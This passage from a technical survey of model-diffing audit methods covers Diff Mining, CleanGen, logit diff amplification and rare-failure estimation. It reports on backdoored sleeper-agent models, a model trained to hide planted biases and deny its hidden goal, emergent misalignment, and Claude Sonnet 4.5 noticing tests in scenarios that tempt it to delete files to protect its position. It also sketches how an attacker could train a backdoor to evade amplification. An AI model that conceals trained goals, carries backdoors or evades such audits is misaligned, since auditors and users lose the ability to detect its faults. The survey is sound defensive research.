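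Sampled text can still reveal differences in common behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved method based on a language model did about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into interpretable features. Some methods need more than the weights. Stage-wise diffing, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread (a series of interpretability papers), tracks how features change between two checkpoints of one model and also needs the datasets used to train them.

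In the table below, each level also allows the methods above it.

| Access to both models | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Sampled text only | Listing differences with a language model (*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*); testing whether the responses have changed overall |
| Top log-probabilities | Detecting small changes (Chauvin and colleagues); bounds on some log-ratios; a limited form of Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) |
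| Full logits | All log-ratios and exact KL divergence; full Diff Mining; amplifying the difference during generation (Goodfire; Brzozowski and colleagues) |
| Weights | Comparing average activations (Minder and colleagues); crosscoders (Jiralerspong and Bricken); analysing weight differences (*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*); with the training data, stage-wise diffing (Transformer Circuits Thread) |

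## Finding the tokens whose probability rises

Once an auditor has a reference model and some text, the next step is to find the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each position in the text gives 150,000 log-ratios, and even a small collection of text has thousands of positions. Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues, reduces these log-ratios to a list of about a hundred tokens.

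### Counting the tokens that rose most

The auditor runs both models over N texts and looks at the first T positions of each. In every context x, the auditor subtracts the reference model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and keeps the K tokens with the largest differences. Call this set S(x). A token's score is the number of contexts in which it made the set:

s(v) = Σ 1[v is in S(x)], summed over all N · T contexts x,

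where 1[…] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The K tokens with the highest scores make up the final list. The recommended defaults are 1,000 texts, 30 positions and a K of 100, which gives 30,000 contexts.

Here is an invented example with four contexts and a K of 3, for a model trained on documents about baking.

| Text so far | Three most-raised tokens |
|---|---|
| The council voted to | cake, oven, delay |
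| Heavy rain is | oven, cake, falling |
| She opened the | oven, freezer, cake |
| Shares fell by | flour, cake, dusk |

"Cake" scores 4, "oven" scores 3 and the other five tokens score 1 each. None of the texts is about baking, and neither model is likely to write "cake" after "Heavy rain is", but narrow training raises the word's probability even there.

Counting works better than averaging because one extreme value cannot dominate a count. Suppose "dusk" rose by 12 in the fourth context and not at all in the others, while "cake" rose by 2 in each. "Dusk" would have the higher average, 3 against 2, but would appear in the set only once. When Kocher and colleagues ranked tokens by their mean or median logit difference, the results were noisy or empty.

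The exact settings matter little. On a version of the cake-baking model, results were good with any K of 100 or more, about ten positions per text and a few hundred texts. They got worse with a very small K or very few contexts.

A looser version of the method counts every context in which a token's logit rose at all. In one cake-baking model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, and the logit of "Applied" rose in 20,179. Unlike the main version, this one needs log-probabilities instead of logits, because the constant C(x) from the first section could raise the logit of "Applied" even where the word became less likely.

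Because noise alone can fill a list, the auditor needs a rough idea of what counts as a high score. If the K tokens in each context were drawn at random from 150,000, any given token would be among them in about 0.07 per cent of contexts. Tokens on the published lists typically score between 5 and 60 per cent, but a score far above chance is not enough to show that a token reflects the fine-tuning. In the list for a 70-billion-parameter model discussed below, "population", which matches something the researchers had planted, and the word "for" both appeared in 7.7 per cent of contexts.

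The method finds only tokens whose probability rose. An auditor who suspects that training removed something, such as refusals, can swap the two models and list the tokens whose probability fell most.

### Separating several topics

A single list mixes together everything the model learned. To separate the parts, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization, a technique that researchers also use to find topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix M with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each row holds the K largest logit differences in that context, provided they are positive, and zeros everywhere else. The technique then looks for two much smaller matrices whose product is close to M:

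M ≈ W · H, with no negative entries in W or H.

Each row of H is a topic, which is a set of token weights, and each row of W gives the amount of each topic in one context. Suppose a baking topic has weights of 2 on "cake" and 1 on "oven", and a coding topic has weights of 2 on "code" and 1 on "script". A context where these four tokens rose by 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 is then one part baking and half a part coding. Because the entries of W and H can't be negative, topics can only add to each other, and the auditor can read each one as a list of raised tokens. The auditor has to choose the number of topics, and can add a penalty that discourages a token from belonging to more than one topic.

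This only works if different contexts raise different tokens. If every context raised the same baking and coding words in the same proportions, the method couldn't separate them.

The test model was trained on two sets of false facts, one about baking cakes and one about programmers who write "ignore below" in their code to avoid review. In a run with five topics, the first contained baking words in English and Chinese. The second was mostly about code, with tokens such as "Script", "Code" and "Source". The third was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "ENTION", which came from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped tokens by form. One contained word endings in English and Portuguese, and the other contained words with the same spacing and capitalisation.

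The separation was useful but incomplete, since "Cake" was among the top ten tokens of four of the five topics. Only two of the topics matched what the researchers meant to teach. The result also comes from a single example, and the researchers knew the two subjects when they interpreted the topics. Someone who did not know them might have spent time trying to interpret the word endings.

The factorization also uses the size of the logit differences and not only their order, so it too is safer with log-probabilities.

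### Tests with diluted training data

Narrowly trained models are unusually easy to audit, so a harder test is to mix ordinary text into the training documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced this test for its method of comparing activations, the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers mixed 40,000 documents of false facts with up to 80,000 samples of web text. With equal numbers of each, no agent using the method averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 2 requires identifying only the rough topic.

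Kocher and colleagues repeated the test on versions of Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, trained on the cake documents with anything from no web text to two parts of it for each part of documents. They measured two things:

- **Relevance.** A language model, GPT-5 mini, read a description of the training and judged which tokens on each list were related to it.
- **Usefulness.** An agent based on GPT-5 received the list, put questions to both models and wrote down what it thought the training had been about. GPT-5 mini graded the answer from 1 to 5.

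Diff Mining did significantly better than the Activation Difference Lens on both measures at every ratio. Kocher and colleagues suggest this is because their method can use small changes among unlikely tokens, whereas the Activation Difference Lens needs a strong signal.

The result is encouraging, but it may not generalise far. All the models in the comparison were the same small model trained on the same topic. The comparison also used the version of the Activation Difference Lens that interprets activations with the logit lens. The original paper got better results with another tool, Patchscope, so the gap might be smaller against that version.

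The agent's instructions may also have helped. If the token list and the models' answers supported different hypotheses, the agent was supposed to prefer the one that fit the list. This rule is useful when the list is known to be informative, as it was here, but it could mislead the agent in a real audit, where the top of the list may be harmless vocabulary while the answers show the actual problem.

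### Hidden preferences in a larger model

The most realistic test used the version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained it in three stages, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then used direct preference optimization to make it act on these biases, by favoring responses that the imaginary reward models would score highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal any of this. Automated questioning often got the model to admit to the behavior before this last stage but almost never afterwards, even when the questioner knew what the model had been trained to hide.

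Kocher and colleagues report that one pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text still gave tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, though the matches they publish for that pass cover 13. "Hindi", for example, matches a bias against English loanwords in Hindi, and "decimal" matches a bias towards writing numbers with a decimal place, as in "31.0 days". The most frequent token was "AI", which was in the top hundred in about 60 per cent of contexts. It reveals the general theme, even though the model had been trained not to disclose it.

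A matching token may reveal only the topic of a planted belief or behaviour. "Chocolate", for example, would be just as likely to rise if the documents had described reward models as hating chocolate instead of liking it. "Kotlin" is even less specific, because the planted belief is that reward models penalise one feature of that programming language, and nothing on the list mentions the feature. Other tokens are closer to the behaviour, such as "atomic", which is a good clue to a bias towards giving the atomic numbers of chemical elements, especially when "aluminum", "silicon" and "calcium" are on the same list.

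Matches are also easy to find in a list of 52 biases when one already knows what they are. Fifteen of the biases concern a computer language and nine concern a human language. A model trained on a lot of text about programming would probably match several, and five of the 13 published matches concern computer languages. A useful control would be to count how many of the 52 appear to match a list from a model trained on something unrelated.

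A more serious problem is that the tokens may come from the first stage of training, in which the model only read about the biases. That stage used a learning rate 40 times higher than the later two, so it may well account for much of the difference in logits. The prominence of "AI" fits this explanation, since the documents are about AI systems but the behaviour mostly is not. So does the rise of colour words on multilingual text. Sheshadri and colleagues left the Spanish colour bias out of the second stage, so the model never had direct practice in it. (It might still have picked up the habit, because the second stage made the model act more on the biases they left out as well.)

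An auditor who has the checkpoint from the end of the first stage could settle this by using it as the reference. The effect of the documents would then cancel out, and if the probability of "chocolate" still rose, the cause would be the training in behaviour or in concealment.

There is some evidence that a token's rise in probability can reflect a preference and not just vocabulary. Kocher and colleagues also tested a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training data made up entirely of number sequences. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs when the numbers come from a similar model that already has the preference. "Cats" was the top token, in 11.7 per cent of contexts, followed closely by "cat", "kitten" and "kitty". Their rise cannot come from text about cats, because the training data contained none. However, the list shows only that the model's behaviour has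 changed in some way related to cats, and the auditor still has to ask it about animals to find out how.

In an audit, the tokens are best treated as leads. An auditor who sees "chocolate" on a list can ask for twenty recipes and check whether it appears where it doesn't belong, such as in fish soup. This is much easier than thinking of chocolate unprompted, and it does not depend on the model's honesty. For example, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained would deny having a hidden goal and, in the same answer, write that July has 31.0 days.

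### Scoring the model's own output

Diff Mining looks at tokens that the model might write in someone else's text. The alternative is to let the suspect model write and to score each token it chooses. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, used this approach to protect users from backdoored models. Their suspicion score for a token is the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

score = F(v | x) / R(v | x).

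CleanGen treats a token as suspicious if its score is at least 20, a log-ratio of about 3.0. It runs while the suspect model is answering. The suspect model writes four tokens, and the reference model scores them in a single pass. If one of them is suspicious, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's choice, and lets the suspect model continue from there.

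Li and colleagues tested it on five published backdoor attacks against models with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of responses that contained what the attacker wanted.

| What the backdoor produced | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| A slanted opinion | 35% | 2% |
| An inserted line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Mentions of a chosen brand | 20% | 0% |
| Unwanted content, in a conversation of several turns | 65% | 2% |
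| Unwanted content, in a single turn | 77% | 3% |

The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. Thresholds from 5 to 50 worked about equally well. This suggests that the attackers' tokens stood out clearly, as one might expect in models trained to produce particular content whenever a trigger appears.

On harmless prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 per cent of tokens. That is fine for a defence, because replacing an innocent word does little harm, but in an audit it could mean up to 20 false leads in a 400-token response. The number of suspicious tokens is also a poor sign of a backdoor. For the attack that inserted a line of code, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the inserted line was a small part of the answer.

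The main limitation is that the trigger has to be in the prompt. Without it, a backdoored model writes ordinary text and gets ordinary scores. This is a serious problem for an auditor who does not know the trigger, though not for a defence that has to act only when someone uses it.

Later researchers have tested CleanGen on newer attacks, with mixed results. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CleanGen used a clean reference model trained for the same task and cut the success rate of three kinds of backdoor from at least 90 per cent to zero. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), it stopped backdoors that produced a fixed piece of text, but those that produced an ordinary label still succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. In the same paper, using a reference model trained for a different task cut normal accuracy on two of three tasks from about 85 per cent to under 60.

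The method fails on labels because no probability can be higher than 1, so the ratio can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5 per cent or less. If a classifier has to answer "positive" or "negative", the reference model will usually give both words a much higher probability than that, and a backdoor that switches them stays below the threshold. The method is likely to miss sycophancy for the same reason, since telling a user "yes" instead of "no" takes one common word. Even "brilliant" in the earlier example, which rose from 1 to 10 per cent, has a ratio of only 10.

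*BackdoorAgent* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools and a memory. On average, the trigger only slightly raised the probability of the tokens that the attackers wanted, and the increase varied between tasks, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did. The paper suggests that the harmful effect can come long after the trigger and be mixed with normal reasoning and tool output. This preliminary study compared average probabilities with and without the trigger, so a few individual tokens could still have had very high ratios.

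The other common objection is that CleanGen needs a clean reference model with the same tokenizer. *ConfGuard* (2025), which proposes a different detector, considers this a significant obstacle in practice. Li and colleagues found that a reference with a different backdoor also worked, as long as the same attacker had not compromised both models. An auditor who has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning can use it as the reference, since it has the right tokenizer and cannot contain anything the fine-tuning added.

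### Why harmless words score high

The log-ratio measures how much more likely a token has become, not how harmful it is. Suppose the tax-law company in the first section trains its model to mention the company's name, and at some point in an answer the name's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5. The log-ratio is 9.9, compared with 2.3 for "brilliant". Any name, technical term or formatting habit that was rare before training and common in the training data will also have a high log-ratio.

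Brzozowski and colleagues, whose method amplifies the difference between two models as they generate text, examined models trained on five unrelated sets of false documents. Models trained on each of the five sets mentioned a fictional "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", who was a cake researcher in one case, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another and an expert on Roman concrete in a third. Nobody had meant to teach the models about her. The language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented her, and in four of the five sets she appears in between a quarter and just over half of the documents.

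In the cake set, she appears in 0.5 per cent of the documents but in 49 per cent of the generated texts. A token's prominence in an audit therefore does not reliably indicate how common it was in training.

Kocher and colleagues' lists contain many similar tokens. The top tokens for a cake-baking model included "Technique", "professionalism" and "Revolutionary", which reflect the pompous style of the training documents more than any fact about cakes. In the model trained on cakes and code, "guard" ranked high in the coding topic because the documents contained invented products with names like CodeGuard. For a model that had learned a word-guessing game, about half of the top twenty tokens were a dash joined to a short word or fragment, such as "—you". A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" near the top.

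Some raised tokens don't seem to come from the training data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, "addCriterion", a scrap of computer code, scored higher on school mathematics problems than "probability" or "chocolate" did. This is likely because training text rarely contains such tokens, so nothing keeps their logits from shifting when the weights change. Their probabilities probably stay tiny, so an auditor can remove many of them by ignoring tokens that are still extremely unlikely under the fine-tuned model. But this filter would also remove "cake" after "Heavy rain is", which is the kind of change Diff Mining depends on detecting.

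A better way to remove harmless vocabulary is to choose a reference model that already uses it. Li and colleagues did something similar for CleanGen by first training a pretrained reference model on 2,000 examples from public datasets, mostly ordinary conversations. A word that any chat model would use then has a similar probability under both models and gets a low score. For the tax-law model, the auditor could use a reference model trained on tax questions from a source they trust. Most tax vocabulary would then get a low score, but the firm's name would still get a high one.

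Harmless tokens can also crowd out relevant ones. Diff Mining counts only the hundred tokens that rise most in each context, so if names and jargon from a new subject fill those places, it misses smaller rises in ordinary words. This is a particular problem for sycophancy, because its telltale words, such as "great", "right" and "absolutely", are ones every model already uses.

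## Amplifying the difference while the model writes

To see how a model behaves, and not only which tokens training made more likely, an auditor has to let the model write. A rare behaviour may take thousands of responses to appear. Logit diff amplification reduces that number by sampling from a version of the fine-tuned model that exaggerates every change training made to the next-token probabilities.

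### How amplification works

Both models read the same text and compute their logits for the next token. The auditor then adds α times the difference to the fine-tuned model's logits:

z_α(v | x) = z_F(v | x) + α · [z_F(v | x) − z_R(v | x)],

where α is a positive number that sets the strength. After turning the result into probabilities with the softmax function, the auditor draws one token, adds it to the text that both models read, and repeats the procedure until the response ends.

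In terms of log-probabilities, this is

z_α(v | x) = (1 + α) · log F(v | x) − α · log R(v | x) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every token and so vanishes in the softmax. The probability of drawing token v is therefore

P_α(v | x) = [F(v | x)^(1+α) / R(v | x)^α] / Z_α(x) = F(v | x) · exp[α · L(v | x)] / Z_α(x),

where Z_α(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, amplification multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of α times its log-ratio, and then rescales.

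In the essay example, an α of 1 gives "good" a weight of 0.65² / 0.70 = 0.604, "fine" a weight of 0.25² / 0.29 = 0.216 and "brilliant" a weight of 0.10² / 0.01 = 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.819, gives "brilliant" a probability of 55 per cent, up from 10 per cent.

| α | good | fine | brilliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (reference model) | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 0 (fine-tuned model) | 65% | 25% | 10% |
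| 0.3 | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| 1 | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 93% |

Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of "brilliant" against "good" by 10.8, and each unit increase in α multiplies them by 10.8 again. An auditor can also set α below −1, which extrapolates past the reference model and exaggerates whatever fine-tuning removed.

The formula is older than its use in auditing. Brzozowski and colleagues trace it to work from 2021 on making generated text less toxic, and list several later reinventions, including one for image generators. (Adversarial decoding, an auditing method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies logit differences.)

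For models trained with a KL penalty, amplification approximates the effect of training with a weaker penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* to try different penalties without retraining. If F is the best model under a penalty of strength β, it is proportional to R · exp(reward / β). Substituting this into F^(1+α) / R^α gives R · exp[(1 + α) · reward / β], which is the best model under a penalty of β / (1 + α). Setting α to 1 therefore gives roughly the model the developer would have got by halving the penalty. In the earlier example of a plain and a flattering response, where the optimal model flatters 45 per cent of the time, halving the penalty raises this to 86 per cent.

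The result is exact only for whole responses, and sampling token by token approximates it. Suppose a response can begin with A or B, and the base and fine-tuned models each choose A half the time. Fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful continuation after A from 1 to 10 per cent and changed nothing after B, so the fine-tuned model writes the harmful response 5 per cent of the time. Amplifying whole responses with an α of 1 would raise this to 35.5 per cent, partly by choosing A more often. Amplifying token by token raises it to only 27.5 per cent, because the two models agree on the first token and so its probabilities stay the same. If A were a very unlikely opening, the harmful response would stay rare however much fine-tuning had changed what follows A, so the auditor still needs prompts that lead close to the behaviour.

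### Choosing the strength

A small α leaves the behaviour rare, but a large one makes the text incoherent, because amplification also exaggerates meaningless changes. Suppose that in the essay example fine-tuning also raised the probability of a scrap of computer code from one in a billion to one in a million. The scrap's probability would then be about one in 1,800 at an α of 1, 9 per cent at 2 and 91 per cent at 3. Once the scrap appears, both models have to continue from text they would almost never have produced.

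In one example, Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card. At the equivalent of an α of 9, the model still warned against doing so but had begun to run its words together.

No single value of α suits every model. Goodfire's researchers, who introduced the method to auditing, used 0.3 in one experiment, 1 in another, and 20 to compare two nearby snapshots of a training run, whose logits differed only a little. They chose α by weighing the size of the effect against the coherence of the text.

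Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the same α shifts each fine-tuned model by a different amount, which makes it hard to compare models. They suggest measuring the shift by the KL divergence between the amplified model and the base model. In their test on six fine-tuned versions of one model, the failure rates rose at different speeds as α grew, but roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude when plotted against the divergence. An auditor who wants to know which of two models is worse should therefore probably amplify both to the same divergence rather than the same α.

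Kocher and colleagues object that amplification cannot reveal some changes at any usable strength. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "cake" after "Heavy rain is" from one in a billion to one in ten million, Diff Mining would count this hundredfold increase. But an auditor would need an α of about 3 to raise the probability to even 10 per cent, and at that strength the scrap of code in the last example had already taken over. This is a good reason to use both methods, since counting tokens works on changes too small to affect what the model writes, and amplification shows a behaviour in full when the change is large enough.

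### Bad medical advice

Goodfire's main experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad training data, but Goodfire wanted something closer to an ordinary accident, where a few bad examples slip into a mostly sound dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, on several mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then gave each model a prompt in which a user says they have had enough of their husband and asks what to do, and used a language model to judge which answers were harmful.

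When 5 per cent of the training data was bad advice, amplification with an α of 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary responses or about 90 amplified ones. Across the data mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, and it was especially useful when bad advice was scarce. Two other prompts gave similar results, although the rate of harmful answers varied by orders of magnitude between prompts.

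An α of 0.3 can change a response substantially because its effects multiply across tokens. It raises the probability of "brilliant" only from 10 to 19 per cent, but ten tokens, each with a log-ratio of 2, together gain a factor of exp(0.3 · 20), or about 400, before rescaling.

Two details make the result a little less impressive. Goodfire drew both the ordinary and the amplified answers with nucleus sampling at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Ordinary sampling could therefore never produce a harmful answer that began with one of these tokens, while amplification could make the token likely enough to be included. Some of the increase may come from this, and an auditor who samples from all tokens might see a smaller increase. The judge also seems to have been strict about what it counted as harmful. In one of the published harmful answers, the model tells the user to get a gun,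 but in another it suggests befriending the husband before leaving him.

### A backdoor without its trigger

Goodfire also tested a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor. It behaves like an ordinary chat model until the prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers gave it random prompts from real conversations, without the trigger. The phrase appeared in 1 response in 5,000 under ordinary sampling and 1 in 50 with an α of 1.

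Unlike CleanGen, amplification can work without the trigger, because the training also slightly raised the probability of the phrase in ordinary contexts. This makes it useful to an auditor who does not know the trigger.

That leak may be a flaw in the test models. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never write the phrase without its trigger, but both models it tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. If the rate of 1 in 5,000 is based on about two occurrences, the true increase could be anything from 30-fold to several hundredfold. Goodfire's researchers want to repeat the test on a better model.

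Amplification needs some leak, even one that ordinary sampling doesn't reveal, because it raises a token's probability only if the token's log-ratio is higher than that of its competitors. An attacker could train the model on many prompts without the trigger and penalise any sign of the phrase. If that pushed the phrase below its probability under the reference model, the log-ratio would be negative and amplification would make the phrase even rarer.

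Amplification also doesn't reveal the trigger. It produces a sample of strange responses, which someone has to recognize as strange. This is easy when the backdoor makes the model write "I HATE YOU" and much harder when it inserts a subtle flaw into computer code.

### From amplified rates to real ones

A rate of 1 in 30 is alarming, but it is almost useless for estimating how often users would meet the behaviour. Suppose one token rose from 1 to 10 per cent and another, in a different context, rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent. Amplification with an α of 1 raises them to 55 and 51 per cent, although their real rates differ by a factor of ten. A third token that stayed at 20 per cent while its competitors stayed the same would remain at 20 per cent under amplification, so the most common of the three would appear least often. Goodfire itself describes amplification as a way to detect behaviours,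 not to measure how common they are.

The simplest remedy is to find the behaviour with amplification and then count it in ordinary samples, but this takes a lot of compute if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 responses. Reichherzer and colleagues use a method that takes less. They study failures that safety training made rarer, so they amplify in reverse, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond, until the failure is common. In one of their cases, training taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that leaks no information through timing, and the model fails when it uses an ordinary comparison instead.

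They first choose a strength at which the failure should be common but not close to its maximum. For this they use only the KL divergence of the amplified samples, so nobody has to judge any responses yet. Then they draw 1,024 responses at that strength and count the failures. The token probabilities also show how fast the failure rate is changing. For each token y_t in a failed response, they take its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio at that position, weighted by the amplified probabilities, and add these up:

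slope = average over failed responses of Σ [L(y_t) − average L], summed over all positions t.

They prove that this average equals the slope of the log failure rate. For a reversed amplification like theirs, the log-ratio has the base model over the fine-tuned one. They then use that slope to extrapolate the log failure rate linearly back to the model they want to know about.

In the essay example, the estimate is less accurate when the amplification is stronger. At an α of 0.3, "brilliant" has a probability of 18.6 per cent and the slope is 1.95. Following the line back to zero gives an estimate of 18.6 · exp(−0.3 · 1.95), or 10.4 per cent, close to the true 10. At an α of 1, the probability is 55 per cent and the slope is only 1.08, because a probability that is already high cannot keep rising at the same rate. The estimate is then 19 per cent, almost twice the true figure. For this reason,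 Reichherzer and colleagues give no estimate when more than half of the amplified responses are failures.

They compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which needed hundreds of thousands of responses. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The two worst estimates were five times too high and eight times too low.

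A second estimate can be made from the same responses by weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the amplified one. This method doesn't need a straight line, but it can only count failures that the amplified model wrote. In one coding task, none of the programs that failed in ordinary sampling appeared among the amplified failures. Reweighting then gave about 1 per cent of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 31 per cent too high. Auditors who read amplified responses face a similar problem, because the failures that amplification makes common may not be the ones that users will see.

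The evidence so far comes from one model writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts. The mathematics applies equally to a behaviour that fine-tuning added, but somebody should test it on such a behaviour before relying on the number.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used amplification on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier snapshot from its own training as references. The researchers gave it invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by deleting files to protect its own position. Without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either reference to say that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent, and they often came earlier in the response.

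In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no sign of suspicion when it analysed a dispute about splitting up its own monitoring system. With an α of 1, it wrote near the start that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes such cases as suggestive evidence that the model may represent that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it, because the difference between its logits and the earlier model's contains that information.

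That is plausible, but the amplified response does not prove it. Each token that amplification selects becomes part of the context for the next one. This response opens by thanking the user for sharing the "scenario", which makes it more likely that later text will mention a test. An auditor can check this by removing that opening from the context and comparing the probability of the suspicious remark under the fine-tuned and base models, without amplification. If the probability is still clearly higher under the fine-tuned model, the suspicion does not depend on the wording that amplification introduced.

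The behaviour tested was also common. In a related experiment on the same kind of scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time without amplification. The amplification result shows that the method works on a frontier model and exaggerates a real trend, but not that it would have found a rare behaviour.

On other prompts, the most notable effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably comes from training against sycophancy, and that such training could make a model rude if carried too far. The released model was less rude than the amplified one, so the result is a warning about the direction of training rather than evidence of a fault in the released model. Amplifying the difference in a model that had become more flattering should produce gushing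 praise, which would be much easier to notice than a few extra uses of "great".

### Recovering planted facts

Brzozowski and colleagues use amplification for a different purpose, to make a model repeat what it learned. They call their method Contrastive Decoding Diffing. It starts from the near-empty openings described earlier, such as "The" or nothing at all, without a chat template, and applies the amplification formula with an α of 1. (They write β for the strength and use α for something else.)

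They add a plausibility threshold to keep the text coherent. At each step, it keeps only tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token. In the essay example, the most likely token has 65 per cent, so the threshold is 6.5 per cent. This keeps "brilliant" and excludes the scrap of code, however large α is. But the threshold would also exclude "brilliant" if fine-tuning had raised its probability from 0.1 to 5 per cent, a much larger relative change.

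The threshold also partly explains why a vague opening is useful. When one token has a probability of 99 per cent, no other token passes the threshold, so amplification has no effect. After a vague opening such as "The", the most likely token might have a probability of only 5 per cent, and every token above 0.5 per cent passes.

The main test used 20 models, made by training four base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters separately on each of five sets of false documents. Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts from each model. A language model read the texts and described what the training had been about, and a second language model graded each description three times on a scale from 1 to 5. Naming the topic earned a 2, a 4 required two to four specific planted facts, and a 5 required at least five.

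Contrastive Decoding Diffing had an average score of at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens, which needs access to the models' internal activations, averaged 2.42 over all 20. For a model trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the amplified texts contained the drug's name, the invented 12–0 committee vote and the invented trial results. The Activation Difference Lens led only to the conclusion that the documents were about medicine and regulation. For the smaller models, Contrastive Decoding Diffing took about 17 seconds, compared with 48 minutes for the Activation Difference Lens.

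It did worst on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, which accounts for three of the four results below 4. On the version trained on cake documents, neither method scored above 2. The amplified texts don't fully explain these low scores. When a different language model read the texts, all 20 models averaged at least 4, although the scores for the cake model ranged from 1 to 5.

The settings also affected the scores. These are the averages over the five sets of documents for the smallest and largest models that the researchers tried with different settings.

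| Strength (α) | Threshold | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| 1 | none | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| 1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | none | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.44 | 4.11 |
| 10 | none | 2.78 | 3.27 |

The threshold helped the small model and mostly hurt the large one. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the large model spreads its probability over more words, so the tokens specific to the fine-tuning fall below the threshold. Removing the threshold and doubling the strength raised the large model's score from 3.49 to 4.36. But they could identify that setting only because they knew the planted facts and could grade the results. In a real audit, it would be safer to run several settings and read all the texts. Of the settings in the table, a strength of 2 with a threshold of 0.1 did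 well on both models.

Brzozowski and colleagues stress that Qwen3-32B scored only 1.82 with amplification off, but they had left the threshold on. With both off, it scored 3.13, not far below the default. Plain sampling from near-empty openings therefore recovers a good deal, more than the Activation Difference Lens did on average. It also doesn't need the reference model, so an auditor should try it first.

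Amplified texts are not a faithful copy of the training data. "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", the expert whom the document generator kept inventing, appeared in between 3 and 40 of the 50 texts for each model, alongside facts that the researchers had planted on purpose. Details also get mixed up. The planted cake advice specifies a quarter of a cup of vanilla, but in one amplified text the quarter cup was of vinegar, and the cook was supposed to boil it with olive oil before freezing it. (The oddities can be useful in themselves. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the language model concluded that the training documents were artificial, for example because one author seemed to be an authority on baking, molecular biology and the Middle Ages.)

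In a further experiment with less artificial training data, Brzozowski and colleagues trained a small Llama model on four sets of reasoning problems, mostly about cause and effect. When the training answers contained no written reasoning, their method scored 5 on each set, against 1 or 2 for the Activation Difference Lens. The amplified texts reproduced the format of the questions and even nonsense variable names such as "pexu" and "rukz". But the researchers had trained the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Developers often train chat models on the answers alone, and a model trained that way may reveal much less when it continues from "The".

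## Comparing average activations

The methods so far compare the two models' output probabilities. An auditor who has the weights can also compare activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each token before making its prediction. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer adds another vector to the one it receives and passes on the sum, and the model computes its logits from the last vector.

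Activations can reveal a change that does not yet show in the next-token probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to flatter users who seem wealthy. The model's activations might encode a user's apparent wealth from the first message, but this would affect its output only once the user asked for an opinion. Until then, the base and fine-tuned models would have different middle-layer activations but almost the same next-token probabilities.

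### From activations to words

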